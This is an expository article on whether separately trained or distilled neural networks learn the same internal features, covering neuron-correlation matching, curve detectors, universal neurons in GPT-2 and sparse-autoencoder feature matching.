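# Feature universality and representational convergence across neural networks

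## What it means for two networks to share a feature

Feature universality is the claim that separately trained neural networks learn the same internal features, such as detectors for curves in images or units that track quotation marks in text. Representational convergence is the related claim that different networks' whole spaces of internal activity grow more alike as the networks become larger or more capable. Both claims belong to interpretability, the effort to work out what happens inside networks whose designers chose the training procedure but did not specify what the networks would learn.

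Whether two networks share a feature matters in practice when developers compress a large network (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). They often do this by training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, which is called distillation. If it goes well, the student behaves much like the teacher. Suppose researchers have found where the teacher encodes some concept, such as the refusal of a harmful request, and use this to monitor the teacher. To monitor the student the same way, they need to know whether it uses the same concept internally. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) studies one such pair, the twelve-layer language model GPT-2 and its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. Researchers can't safely assume that the student uses the same concept, because components in the teacher's upper layers have no direct counterpart in a network half as deep.

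The answer turns on what "the same concept" means, and researchers mean at least five different things by it.

### Layers, directions and superposition

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by learned weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the resulting list is the activation of one neuron, and the whole list is the activation vector, or the network's representation of that input at that layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) stacks these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Comparing two networks then means comparing two of these matrices. Their rows correspond because both networks received the same inputs, but their columns do not, since there is no reason to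 expect neuron 17 in one network to play the same role as neuron 17 in the other. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes internally. The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per property. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, more broadly treats features as directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The feature's value is the number d·h, found by multiplying each activation in the vector h by the matching entry of a direction d and adding the products. A single neuron is the special case in which d has one entry equal to 1 and zeros everywhere else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a feature's activation predict the concept and have a causal effect, so that pushing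 the activations along d changes what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that some concepts do not lie along a straight line, and that a direction which steers refusal may be only one of several places where a model encodes refusal.

Features are identified with directions rather than neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This is possible because a layer of n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular, and features that rarely occur together will rarely interfere. Olah and colleagues traced a case in which one layer has a clean car detector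 and the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. If the hypothesis is right, two networks could encode the same features in different combinations of neurons and have no neuron in common.

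### The distillation loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed that one should think of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, free of any particular set of weights. A teacher that classifies images gives a probability to every possible answer, and its wrong answers are informative. It may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is many times the chance of its being a carrot. The student trains on the full set of probabilities. Write P(y|x) for the teacher's probability of output y given input x, and Q(y|x) for the student's. The loss is the average, over inputs x, of

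KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y|x) · log [ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ], with the sum running over all outputs y.

The KL divergence is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, weighted by the teacher's probability. It is zero when the two networks assign the same probability to every output and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ P log Q, which is larger than the KL term by the teacher's own entropy. That entropy does not depend on the student, so the best student is the same under either loss. They also divided both networks' raw output scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distributions and gives unlikely answers more influence, and they often added a smaller term for the correct labels.

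The formula includes no internal activations from either network, so the student can reach a low loss by any internal route that its architecture allows. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes closing this gap with an extra term that rewards the student for matching the teacher's internal circuits. Such a term would be redundant if matching the teacher's outputs already guaranteed that the circuits matched.

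Student networks seem to learn more than the examples they copy. In one experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the handwritten digits on which a student copied its teacher. After they corrected one number, the student's learned bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's probabilities for other digits had evidently carried information about what a 3 looks like. The experiment measured only the student's answers, so it doesn't show that the student had acquired the teacher's concept of a 3.

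### Five senses of "the same"

In the loosest sense, two networks share a feature if they behave the same way, producing the same outputs from the same inputs. The distillation loss measures this agreement, which is easy to check because the outputs have fixed meanings. But two networks can agree in their outputs and still rely on dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out. The outputs may also agree only because the test inputs were easy.

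In a closer sense, two networks share a feature when they hold the same information. To test this, researchers fit a simple readout, usually a weighted sum of activations, to predict some property from a layer. If a readout can predict from either network whether a sentence is about medicine, both networks hold that information. Their spaces may otherwise differ by any invertible linear map, meaning any stretching, shearing or turning that can be undone. This standard is permissive, because a network may not use the information that a readout can recover. Similarity scores that ignore invertible linear maps also fail when there are too few test inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such a score gives the same value to every representation, apart from degenerate cases, once a layer has at least as many neurons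 as the test has inputs.

One can instead require that both networks preserve the same relations among inputs. To test this, one measures how close every pair of inputs lies in each network's activation space, then compares the two tables of closeness. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) calls such a table a kernel, with entries K(x, x′) = f(x)·f(x′), where f(x) is the representation of x, and hypothesizes that these kernels converge. Rotating or reflecting a space preserves its distances, but stretching it changes them, so this standard rules out many pairs of networks that would pass the readout test.

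Comparing two networks neuron by neuron can miss features they share if one network's layer is a rotation of the other's. For example, suppose network A has a layer of two neurons, one for curved outlines and one for fur. Network B has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons compute (curve − fur)/√2 and (curve + fur)/√2.

| Image | A, neuron 1 (curve) | A, neuron 2 (fur) | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 |
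|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fur rug | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Curled-up cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every distance and inner product between images is the same in A and B. For example, the cat is at distance 1 from both the ball and the rug in each network. A score that compares these relations will therefore show a perfect match. But B has no curve neuron and no fur neuron. Across the four images, each neuron of A correlates with each neuron of B at 0.71 in absolute value, so a neuron-by-neuron search would find only a moderate resemblance, even though the two spaces differ only by a rotation. B still has the curve feature as a direction. Adding 0.71 times neuron 1 to 0.71 times neuron 2 gives 1, 0, 1, 0 down the rows, which exactly matches A's curve neuron.

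B can also produce the same outputs as A, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Kornblith and colleagues show that multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix, and the following weights by its inverse, leaves the output unchanged. But a layer that ends in ReLU cannot output a negative number, such as the rug's −0.71. Where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons form what Barez and colleagues call a privileged basis, and the features cannot be rotated freely. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its result) has no such function, so its features may lie along any axes. Matching single neurons is therefore sensible to try in a ReLU layer, but much less so in the residual stream.

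Stretching a representation along one axis, by contrast, preserves its information but changes the relative distances between inputs. If we multiply the output of A's fur neuron by ten, any readout still works once it divides that output by ten, but the cat now lies ten times as far from the ball as from the rug.

Two networks share an individual feature when a direction in one and a direction in the other respond to the same property. If one network's representations are an exact rotation of the other's, the rotation gives this pairing directly. Real networks never match perfectly, and distances between inputs depend mainly on the few directions along which activations vary most. A high similarity score based on these distances can therefore reflect a handful of dominant properties, while rarer ones have no counterpart in the other network. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational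 Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish "translation", the ability to map one network's representations into the other's, from "concept consistency", a one-to-one match between concepts, and criticize existing methods for rarely making clear which they aim to measure. Pairing features by their activations can also mislead, because different features can be active on the same inputs. Olah and colleagues imagine a detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another, whose activations would rise and fall together on ordinary photographs.

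In the most demanding sense, two networks share a feature only if they compute it in the same way. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them, and two networks could have the same feature but produce it with different circuits. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then joins them into one detector that works for both. Olah and colleagues remark that it would have been easier to look for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. A network that did this would agree with InceptionV1 on normal dogs but not on a picture of scrambled dog parts. Drawing on the philosophy of mind, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that correlation alone cannot settle what a state means. If bad light makes a horse trigger the "dog" state, the state could mean "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". On the theories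 they favour, what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, which a table of distances does not record.

These senses run roughly from lax to strict, but two networks can meet a stricter one without meeting every laxer one. For example, two networks may have nearly identical representations at one layer but give different answers because their later layers differ.

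### The universality claim

Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they described as deliberately speculative. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also calls universality "convergent learning". Olah and colleagues wrote that the strongest form of the claim would allow something like a periodic table of visual features, which researchers could catalogue once and look up in every new model. If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch. They called their own evidence anecdotal and wrote that, for better evidence, researchers would need to characterise several features, show that those very features (and not merely correlated ones) recur in many models, and then show that the same weights connect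 them.

The universality claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that networks come to share high-level features, however each network builds them. The strong form is that they also share the circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contains a blunt version of the strong form, in which the same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques.

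The meanings of these labels vary between papers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) uses "weak" for the view that networks follow common underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For example, two networks that add numbers on a clock face could both work by rotation but use different frequencies. Barez and colleagues likewise count shared algorithms as weak universality even where the representations differ, and reserve "strong" for representations that approach a common form. Weak universality in either of these senses does not guarantee even one shared feature. Someone who hopes to find a teacher's features in a student should therefore check which definition is being used before treating evidence for "weak universality" as encouraging.

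### Why independent networks bear on a distilled student

Most research on universality compares networks trained independently, whereas a student learns directly from its teacher. The research is still relevant to distillation because the distillation loss constrains only the student's outputs. The student's internals therefore depend on its architecture, its data and the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss. If these same factors lead independently trained networks to the same features, they should lead a student to its teacher's features too, especially since the student has the teacher's full output probabilities to guide it. This argument suggests that the match between independent networks is roughly a lower bound on the match between teacher and student.

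Comparing a student with its teacher may not give a reliable lower bound on feature sharing. A student is usually smaller than its teacher, and with fewer neurons it may have to drop features or pack them more tightly, a constraint that doesn't apply to two independent networks of equal size. Developers may also distil on a narrow set of inputs, in which case training doesn't push the student to learn features that those inputs never use. The comparison can also overstate convergence. If developers start the student from a copy of some of the teacher's weights, the two may share features because of the copying, and their similarity is then not evidence of convergence.

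The goal here is to estimate the prior probability, before inspecting a student network, that it shares a particular concept with its teacher. Evidence about independent networks can inform that estimate only for the sense of "the same" that was measured. A high score for similarity in the relations among inputs makes it more likely that a student arranges its inputs as its teacher does. The same score is much weaker evidence that the student has a counterpart to the teacher's refusal direction, and weaker still that the student's refusals depend on that counterpart.

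## Matching single neurons across networks

The most direct way to find features that two networks share is to look for matching neurons. Researchers run the same inputs through both networks, record every neuron's activations, and search for pairs, one neuron from each network, whose activations rise and fall together. A close match suggests that both networks encode the same property and that each has a neuron for it, which is a stricter condition than both representing it as a direction. A failed match is harder to interpret, as in the earlier example of the rotated curve and fur neurons.

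### Correlating and pairing neurons

Let a_i be the activation of neuron i in network A, and b_j the activation of neuron j in network B on the same input. Their Pearson correlation is

r_ij = E[(a_i − μ_i)(b_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j),

where E is the average over all inputs, μ is a neuron's mean activation and σ is its standard deviation. For image networks the average also runs over positions in the image, and for language models it runs over tokens (words or pieces of words). A value of 1 means that the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The formula ignores how strongly each neuron fires overall. That is sensible, since the next layer's weights can make up for a neuron that is uniformly twice as active.

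The result is a table with one row per neuron in A and one column per neuron in B. In this invented example, A1 and A2 respond to faces, while B has only one face neuron, B1. A3 and B3 respond to green objects.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Best-match assignment takes the largest number in each row. It pairs A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for an average correlation of 0.8. One-to-one assignment gives every neuron a different partner and maximises the total correlation. It pairs A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, for an average of 0.63. A2's correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.3 even though network B detects faces, because B's only face neuron is paired with A1. Some later studies instead use mutual nearest neighbours, keeping a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. In this table, that method keeps A1–B1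 and A3–B3 and leaves A2 unpaired.

Best-match scores also have an upward bias. The largest of many correlations will be fairly high by chance, and it tends to rise with network size because there are more neurons to compare. So a raw score needs a null baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives when no real relation exists.

### Four copies of one image classifier

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt at this measurement in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four copies of an image classifier derived from AlexNet, changing only the random starting weights. All four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84% on the validation images. Li and colleagues then compared the copies layer by layer. In the five convolutional layers, a "neuron" is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.

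In the first layer, many neurons had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while the worst matches had correlations around 0.3. For most neurons, the best match and the one-to-one partner were the same. Matching became much harder in the later layers.

| Layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Error when predicting one network from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 |
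| 3 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 |

The 0.5 cutoff was modest and had no null baseline, so the trend is more informative than any single percentage. Correlation could also have missed nonlinear relations between neurons. Li and colleagues checked this with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's, whether or not the relation is linear. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

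Li and colleagues next asked whether a neuron without a single partner could be predicted from a combination of a few neurons. They trained a linear map from one network's layer to the other's, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough to predict each neuron in the other network, and in the second layer, 2.5. Accuracy dropped little in the second layer and somewhat more in the first. They called such a code "slightly distributed".

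From the third layer up, the maps predicted badly even without a penalty, as the last column of the table shows. Their errors, near 0.48, were about the same as with the heaviest penalty, which leaves a map almost no weights. This suggests that the networks had learned different things, but the fitting was probably also at fault. In the fourth layer, a light penalty lowered the error from 0.478 to 0.423, and fitting without a penalty could have produced the same weights but didn't. Li and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the poor results.

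Their last method allowed many-to-many matches. They built one graph from the neurons of both networks, linked strongly correlated neurons, and split the graph into tightly linked groups. One group had four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. As with A1 and A2 in the example above, one-to-one matching would have left a neuron unmatched. Other groups contained neurons from only one network. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks shared small subspaces but not the particular axes within them, and that some features were rare and not learned every time.

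### Curve detectors

Researchers can use correlation to match two neurons without knowing what either detects. Those who studied curve detectors instead examined a few neurons in one network closely, then looked for similar ones in other networks.

InceptionV1 has a group of ten neurons in a middle layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves, although the network was not trained to find them. Each neuron fires most strongly for curves at one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it. The neurons respond to curves of a wide range of sizes and are mostly unaffected by colour, brightness and texture.

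Much of what researchers know about these neurons comes from the group that wrote *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). In 2020, the group tested the neurons in several ways. Images optimised to maximally excite each neuron always showed curves, even when the group pushed for variety. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly one chosen neuron had responded to them. The neuron's activation cleanly separated the categories.

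Photographs contain more than curves, so the group also drew artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the group rounded the corners. To measure orientation more precisely, they rotated images and plotted each neuron's activation against the angle. Each of these tuning curves had a single bump, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

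The results were less clear for weak activations. Most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves barely activated the neuron, partly because strong activations are rare and partly because of labelling errors. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

*Curve Circuits* added evidence from the weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues traced how the network builds curve detectors from earlier line and edge detectors, then used the same ideas to set a small network's weights by hand. Its curve neurons approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is unusually strong evidence for a feature and its circuit, but it concerns one network.

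The evidence that other networks have curve detectors was much more casual. The group reported finding them in every vision model they had explored in detail, including some trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. This came from inspection, with no match rate or null baseline, and the group planned a separate article to compare models. A careful comparison would have to deal with lookalikes. For example, the top images for one neuron in InceptionV1's next layer show that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, though it looks like a curve detector with odd side responses. It could easily correlate with a true curve detector in another network, which is the kind of false match that Olah and colleagues had in mind when they asked for evidence beyond correlated features.

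Later work found curve features that no single neuron represents. The tuning curves of InceptionV1's neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found latents that respond to curves in several of those gaps. The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into two single-curve latents, with a leftover double-curve latent that shrank as Gorton increased the pressure for sparsity. Gorton called the work a very early report and offered examples instead of a systematic count, but the examples show how neuron matching can miss a shared feature. If another network had a dedicated neuron for one of the missing orientations, matching would find no clean partner for it in InceptionV1, although InceptionV1 encodes the feature.

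In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues reported curve detectors in a vision transformer, an architecture very different from InceptionV1. It cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. In the second layer, they found latents that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. They used the same kind of tuning curve as the InceptionV1 studies, so the comparison is based on what the features respond to and not just a shared label. It doesn't establish that the two architectures compute curves in the same way. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the latents easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer.

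### Shared neurons in unlike vision models

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied correlation matching to eight vision models that differ in architecture, training data and task. Five recognise or encode images and three generate them. The researchers had a generator produce 1,600 images and passed these to a recognition model, which gave them activations from both models for the same images. They resized the activation maps to a common grid and correlated neurons across all layers. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five best matches. They then merged pairs across models and grouped near-duplicates.

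This typically left around 50 shared concepts, including noses, outlines and the colour red. The researchers also used the matches to generate images, by searching for an input that would make a generator's matched neurons behave like those of a recognition model processing a photograph. With dog photographs and a generator trained on cats, the search produced cats in the dogs' poses, so the matched neurons carry information about the layout of an image. But the number of shared concepts is little guide to what fraction of each model's neurons have counterparts in other models.

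### Universal neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) set out to measure what share of neurons recur across networks. They ran 100 million tokens of text through each of five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds, and compared every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. They chose copies with the same architecture and data because this setup was the most favourable to universality. The neurons came from the transformer's MLP blocks, which, unlike the residual stream, have a privileged basis.

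To correct for luck, they computed an excess correlation for each neuron:

excess_i = average over the other models of [max_j r_ij − max_j r̄_ij].

The excess is the strength of a neuron's best match in another model, minus the strength of its best match after the activations in each layer of that model are mixed with a random matrix. The mixed layers keep roughly the same information but have arbitrary axes, so a high excess means that a neuron resembles another neuron much more than it resembles a random direction.

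In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues noted that there is no principled cutoff, and the choice greatly affects the share. A later study of GPT-2 small found 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

The neurons that matched were easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. Others track the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as medicine. The matching neurons are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. A neuron with a close match in one copy generally had one in all the others.

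Some of the matched neurons also have identifiable effects. One in GPT-2's final layer makes the model's predictions less certain but barely changes which words it favours. When the researchers raised this neuron's activation, the model's predictions became more spread out.

The 4.16% for GPT-2 small came from fully trained models, so it didn't show when the matches appear. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five copies of GPT-2 small at 25%, 50% and 75% of training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% to 5.71%, so most of the matches existed by the first checkpoint. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16% because the study used 5 million tokens and classified neurons separately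 for each pair of models.

Nandan and colleagues also set the output of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The change was substantial, and largest when the neurons were in the first layer. Deleting non-universal neurons had little effect. This contrast is hard to interpret, partly because it is unclear how many non-universal neurons were deleted. They describe deleting all of them, which would be around 94% of the total, and it would be very surprising if that barely changed the model's predictions. But the paper also calls these neurons a control group, so the set may have been smaller. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so a fair test would compare them with non-universal neurons whose weights are equally large. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter to the output, but not whether they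 matter more than other neurons with similarly large weights.

Gurnee and colleagues had also wondered whether universal neurons become rarer in larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested this on language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and Qwen-2.5, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's single best match. The count followed a power law,

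number of matched neurons = c · x^α,

where x is the number of neurons in each model and α was between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, and the matched share falls by 60%. Larger models have more neurons in common, in other words, but an even larger number without partners.

The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so its results need to be compared with a null baseline. In a large square table of independent random numbers, about half the rows would contain a mutual best match. Real activations are far from independent, and Dravid and colleagues found very few matches and no trend with size when they ran the procedure on untrained networks. The trend also vanished in trained networks when they scrambled the correspondence between inputs. Chance doesn't explain the growth in the number of matches, although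 some of the individual pairs may be weak.

As models grew, the matched neurons became more selective and more specialised in domains such as code and mathematics, while the unmatched ones remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with superposition. A network can dedicate neurons to only its most useful features, which are likely to be the same in every network. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. This explanation predicts both the shrinking share of matched neurons and their growing selectivity, but it assumes superposition, so the fit is not independent proof of it.

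### Which visual properties recur

Neuron matching favours features that have a neuron of their own. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that recur regardless of how networks divide them among neurons. They showed 22,248 object photographs to 162 vision models and measured how similar every pair of images was in each model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, giving every image a non-negative score on each. A dimension might group animals together, or red things. Finally, they matched the dimensions one-to-one between models, corrected the agreement for chance by shuffling the images, and averaged it.

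The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of this noise ceiling.

The dimensions that recurred most often were about kinds of objects. Human raters judged that 80% of them had a semantic theme, sometimes mixed with a visual one, and could not interpret 4%. They could not interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how universal its dimensions were. Training on a narrow range of images or tasks seemed to matter more. A model trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, about half that of otherwise similar models trained on varied objects. Among 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal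 dimensions, and one trained to remove noise from images had the least universal.

The shared dimensions explained no more of a model's similarity table than the unshared ones did. A large part of how each model arranges its images was therefore specific to that model. The photographs all showed everyday objects, and the method cannot recover features in superposition, so these results provide little evidence about rare or abstract concepts.

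### Different features or different neurons

The low match rate in language models could mean that the networks learned different features, or that they learned the same features but spread them over neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, and took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most purposes.

This probably explains at least part of the gap. Li and colleagues could predict many unmatched neurons from a handful of neurons in the other network, at least in the first two layers. Gorton found curve features in InceptionV1 that no single neuron represents cleanly. Duplicate neurons also complicate the count. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text, and each counts separately even though they may all represent one feature. A match rate of 1% of neurons therefore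 doesn't mean that only 1% of features match.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how freely a network's neurons can vary. They took a trained image classifier, randomly rotated one layer's activations before the nonlinear step, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. The retrained layers could not compensate for the rotation. When they repeated this for successive layers, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had never been trained. The particular axes therefore matter, as expected of a privileged basis.

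But separately trained networks did not end up with the same axes. Brown and colleagues found the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between two networks and measured their overall agreement. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed it. In all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks agreed more than two trained ones. This is compatible with the very low counts that Dravid and colleagues got from untrained models, because overall agreement adds up many weak resemblances, while a mutual best match requires each neuron to be the other's closest match. Together, the experiments suggest that many sets of axes work well and that training can lead to any of them.

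Misaligned neurons can't explain all of the mismatch between networks. The similarity tables that Mahner and colleagues used stay the same when a layer is rotated, so their scores would have been near the ceiling if the networks differed only in their axes. The median score was about a quarter of the ceiling. Stretching and the limits of their decomposition could account for some of the shortfall, and vision models may differ from language models in this respect. Still, some of the shortfall probably comes from features that some models have and others lack.

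Failing to find a matching neuron is therefore only weak evidence that a student network lacks a particular concept from its teacher. A match is much stronger evidence that the student has the concept, particularly if the neuron responds to the same artificial inputs and has the same effect on the output. Match rates also depend on how the student is initialized. When Brown and colleagues trained a second network on top of another network's first two blocks, which were kept frozen, neurons in the later layers matched considerably better, even though those layers started from new random weights. Match rates between independent networks may therefore underestimate the rate for a student that keeps some of its teacher's early layers.

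## Matching sparse autoencoder features between separately trained models

Neuron matching misses a shared feature when the two networks encode it along directions that don't align with any single neuron. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained on the activations of one layer, avoid this problem by estimating the directions along which that layer encodes features. Researchers can then match these directions between networks, even in the residual stream, where single neurons have no special meaning. But this adds a second source of error, because two SAEs trained on the same layer often learn different directions.

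### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer's activation vector h has d numbers. An SAE rewrites it using F latents, where F is usually several times larger than d:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, multiplies h by learned weights, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ, such as ReLU. The result z has one activation per latent. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the original vector. Each latent i has its own column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, and ĥ is a bias plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training lowers the average of

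L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ |z_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by α, grows with the total activation of the latents, so it pushes most of them to zero on any given input.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this kind of SAE on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, fixing the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, without making the code any sparser. Many later SAEs drop the penalty. A TopK SAE sets all but the k most active latents to zero for each input, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

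In the earlier example of curves and fur, an SAE with two latents could find both features in the rotated network B, with decoder directions (0.71, 0.71) for curves and (−0.71, 0.71) for fur. The curled-up cat, whose activations are (0, 1.41), would activate each latent at a strength of 1.

If the SAE has a third latent, that latent can point straight at the cat, along (0, 1), and reconstruct the cat alone with an activation of 1.41. This is less than the previous total of 2, so the loss is lower when the curve latent stays off for a curved cat. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the same problem in language models. A latent for words that start with L may fail to fire on "lion" if the dictionary also has a latent for that word. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and the estimate depends partly on how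 many other latents the SAE has.

### Pairing two dictionaries

To compare two networks after training, researchers typically do the following:

1. They train an SAE on a chosen layer of each network.
2. They run the same text through both networks and record how strongly every latent fires on every token.
3. They correlate each latent of network A with each latent of network B, using the same formula as for neurons, and pair each latent in A with its best match.
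4. They may remove pairs that fail some test, such as a minimum correlation.
5. They score what is left and compare the score with that of randomly paired latents.

The second step requires both networks to divide text into the same tokens. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by aligning stretches of text and training a single dictionary for several models. The third step uses activations because the two networks' decoder directions are in different spaces, so the angle between them is meaningless.

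Bricken and colleagues correlated individual latents between two one-layer transformers trained with different random seeds. They took no firm position on whether networks are really composed of features, but wrote that their universality results suggest features "have some existence beyond individual models". Their results are evidence that individual latents can match across models, though only for very small networks of the same design.

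### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tried a harder comparison, matching features across architectures between Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, whereas Mamba keeps a running state that it updates at each token. Both models were trained on the same dataset and used the same tokenizer.

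Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every block of each model, which gave them 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then ran a million tokens through both models and found each Pythia latent's best match anywhere in Mamba. They also matched the Pythia latents to two other sets of dictionaries, as upper bounds for the comparison.

| Where the best match comes from | Average correlation |
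|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

The first row compares SAEs trained on the same model, so it serves as a noise ceiling. The Mamba average is 0.26 below a perfect match, and 0.19 of that gap appears even when only the SAEs differ. Changing the architecture seems to reduce similarity only slightly more than changing the model's seed does. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because there were twice as many Mamba dictionaries to search, which tends to raise best-match scores.

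More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These were mostly very simple, firing on a single word, word fragment or punctuation mark. Matches with correlations between about 0.3 and 0.8 tended to involve more complex themes, with both latents responding to the theme but most strongly to different examples. The latents with the lowest correlations were mostly uninterpretable. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the latents' complexity, and its ratings showed the same trend.

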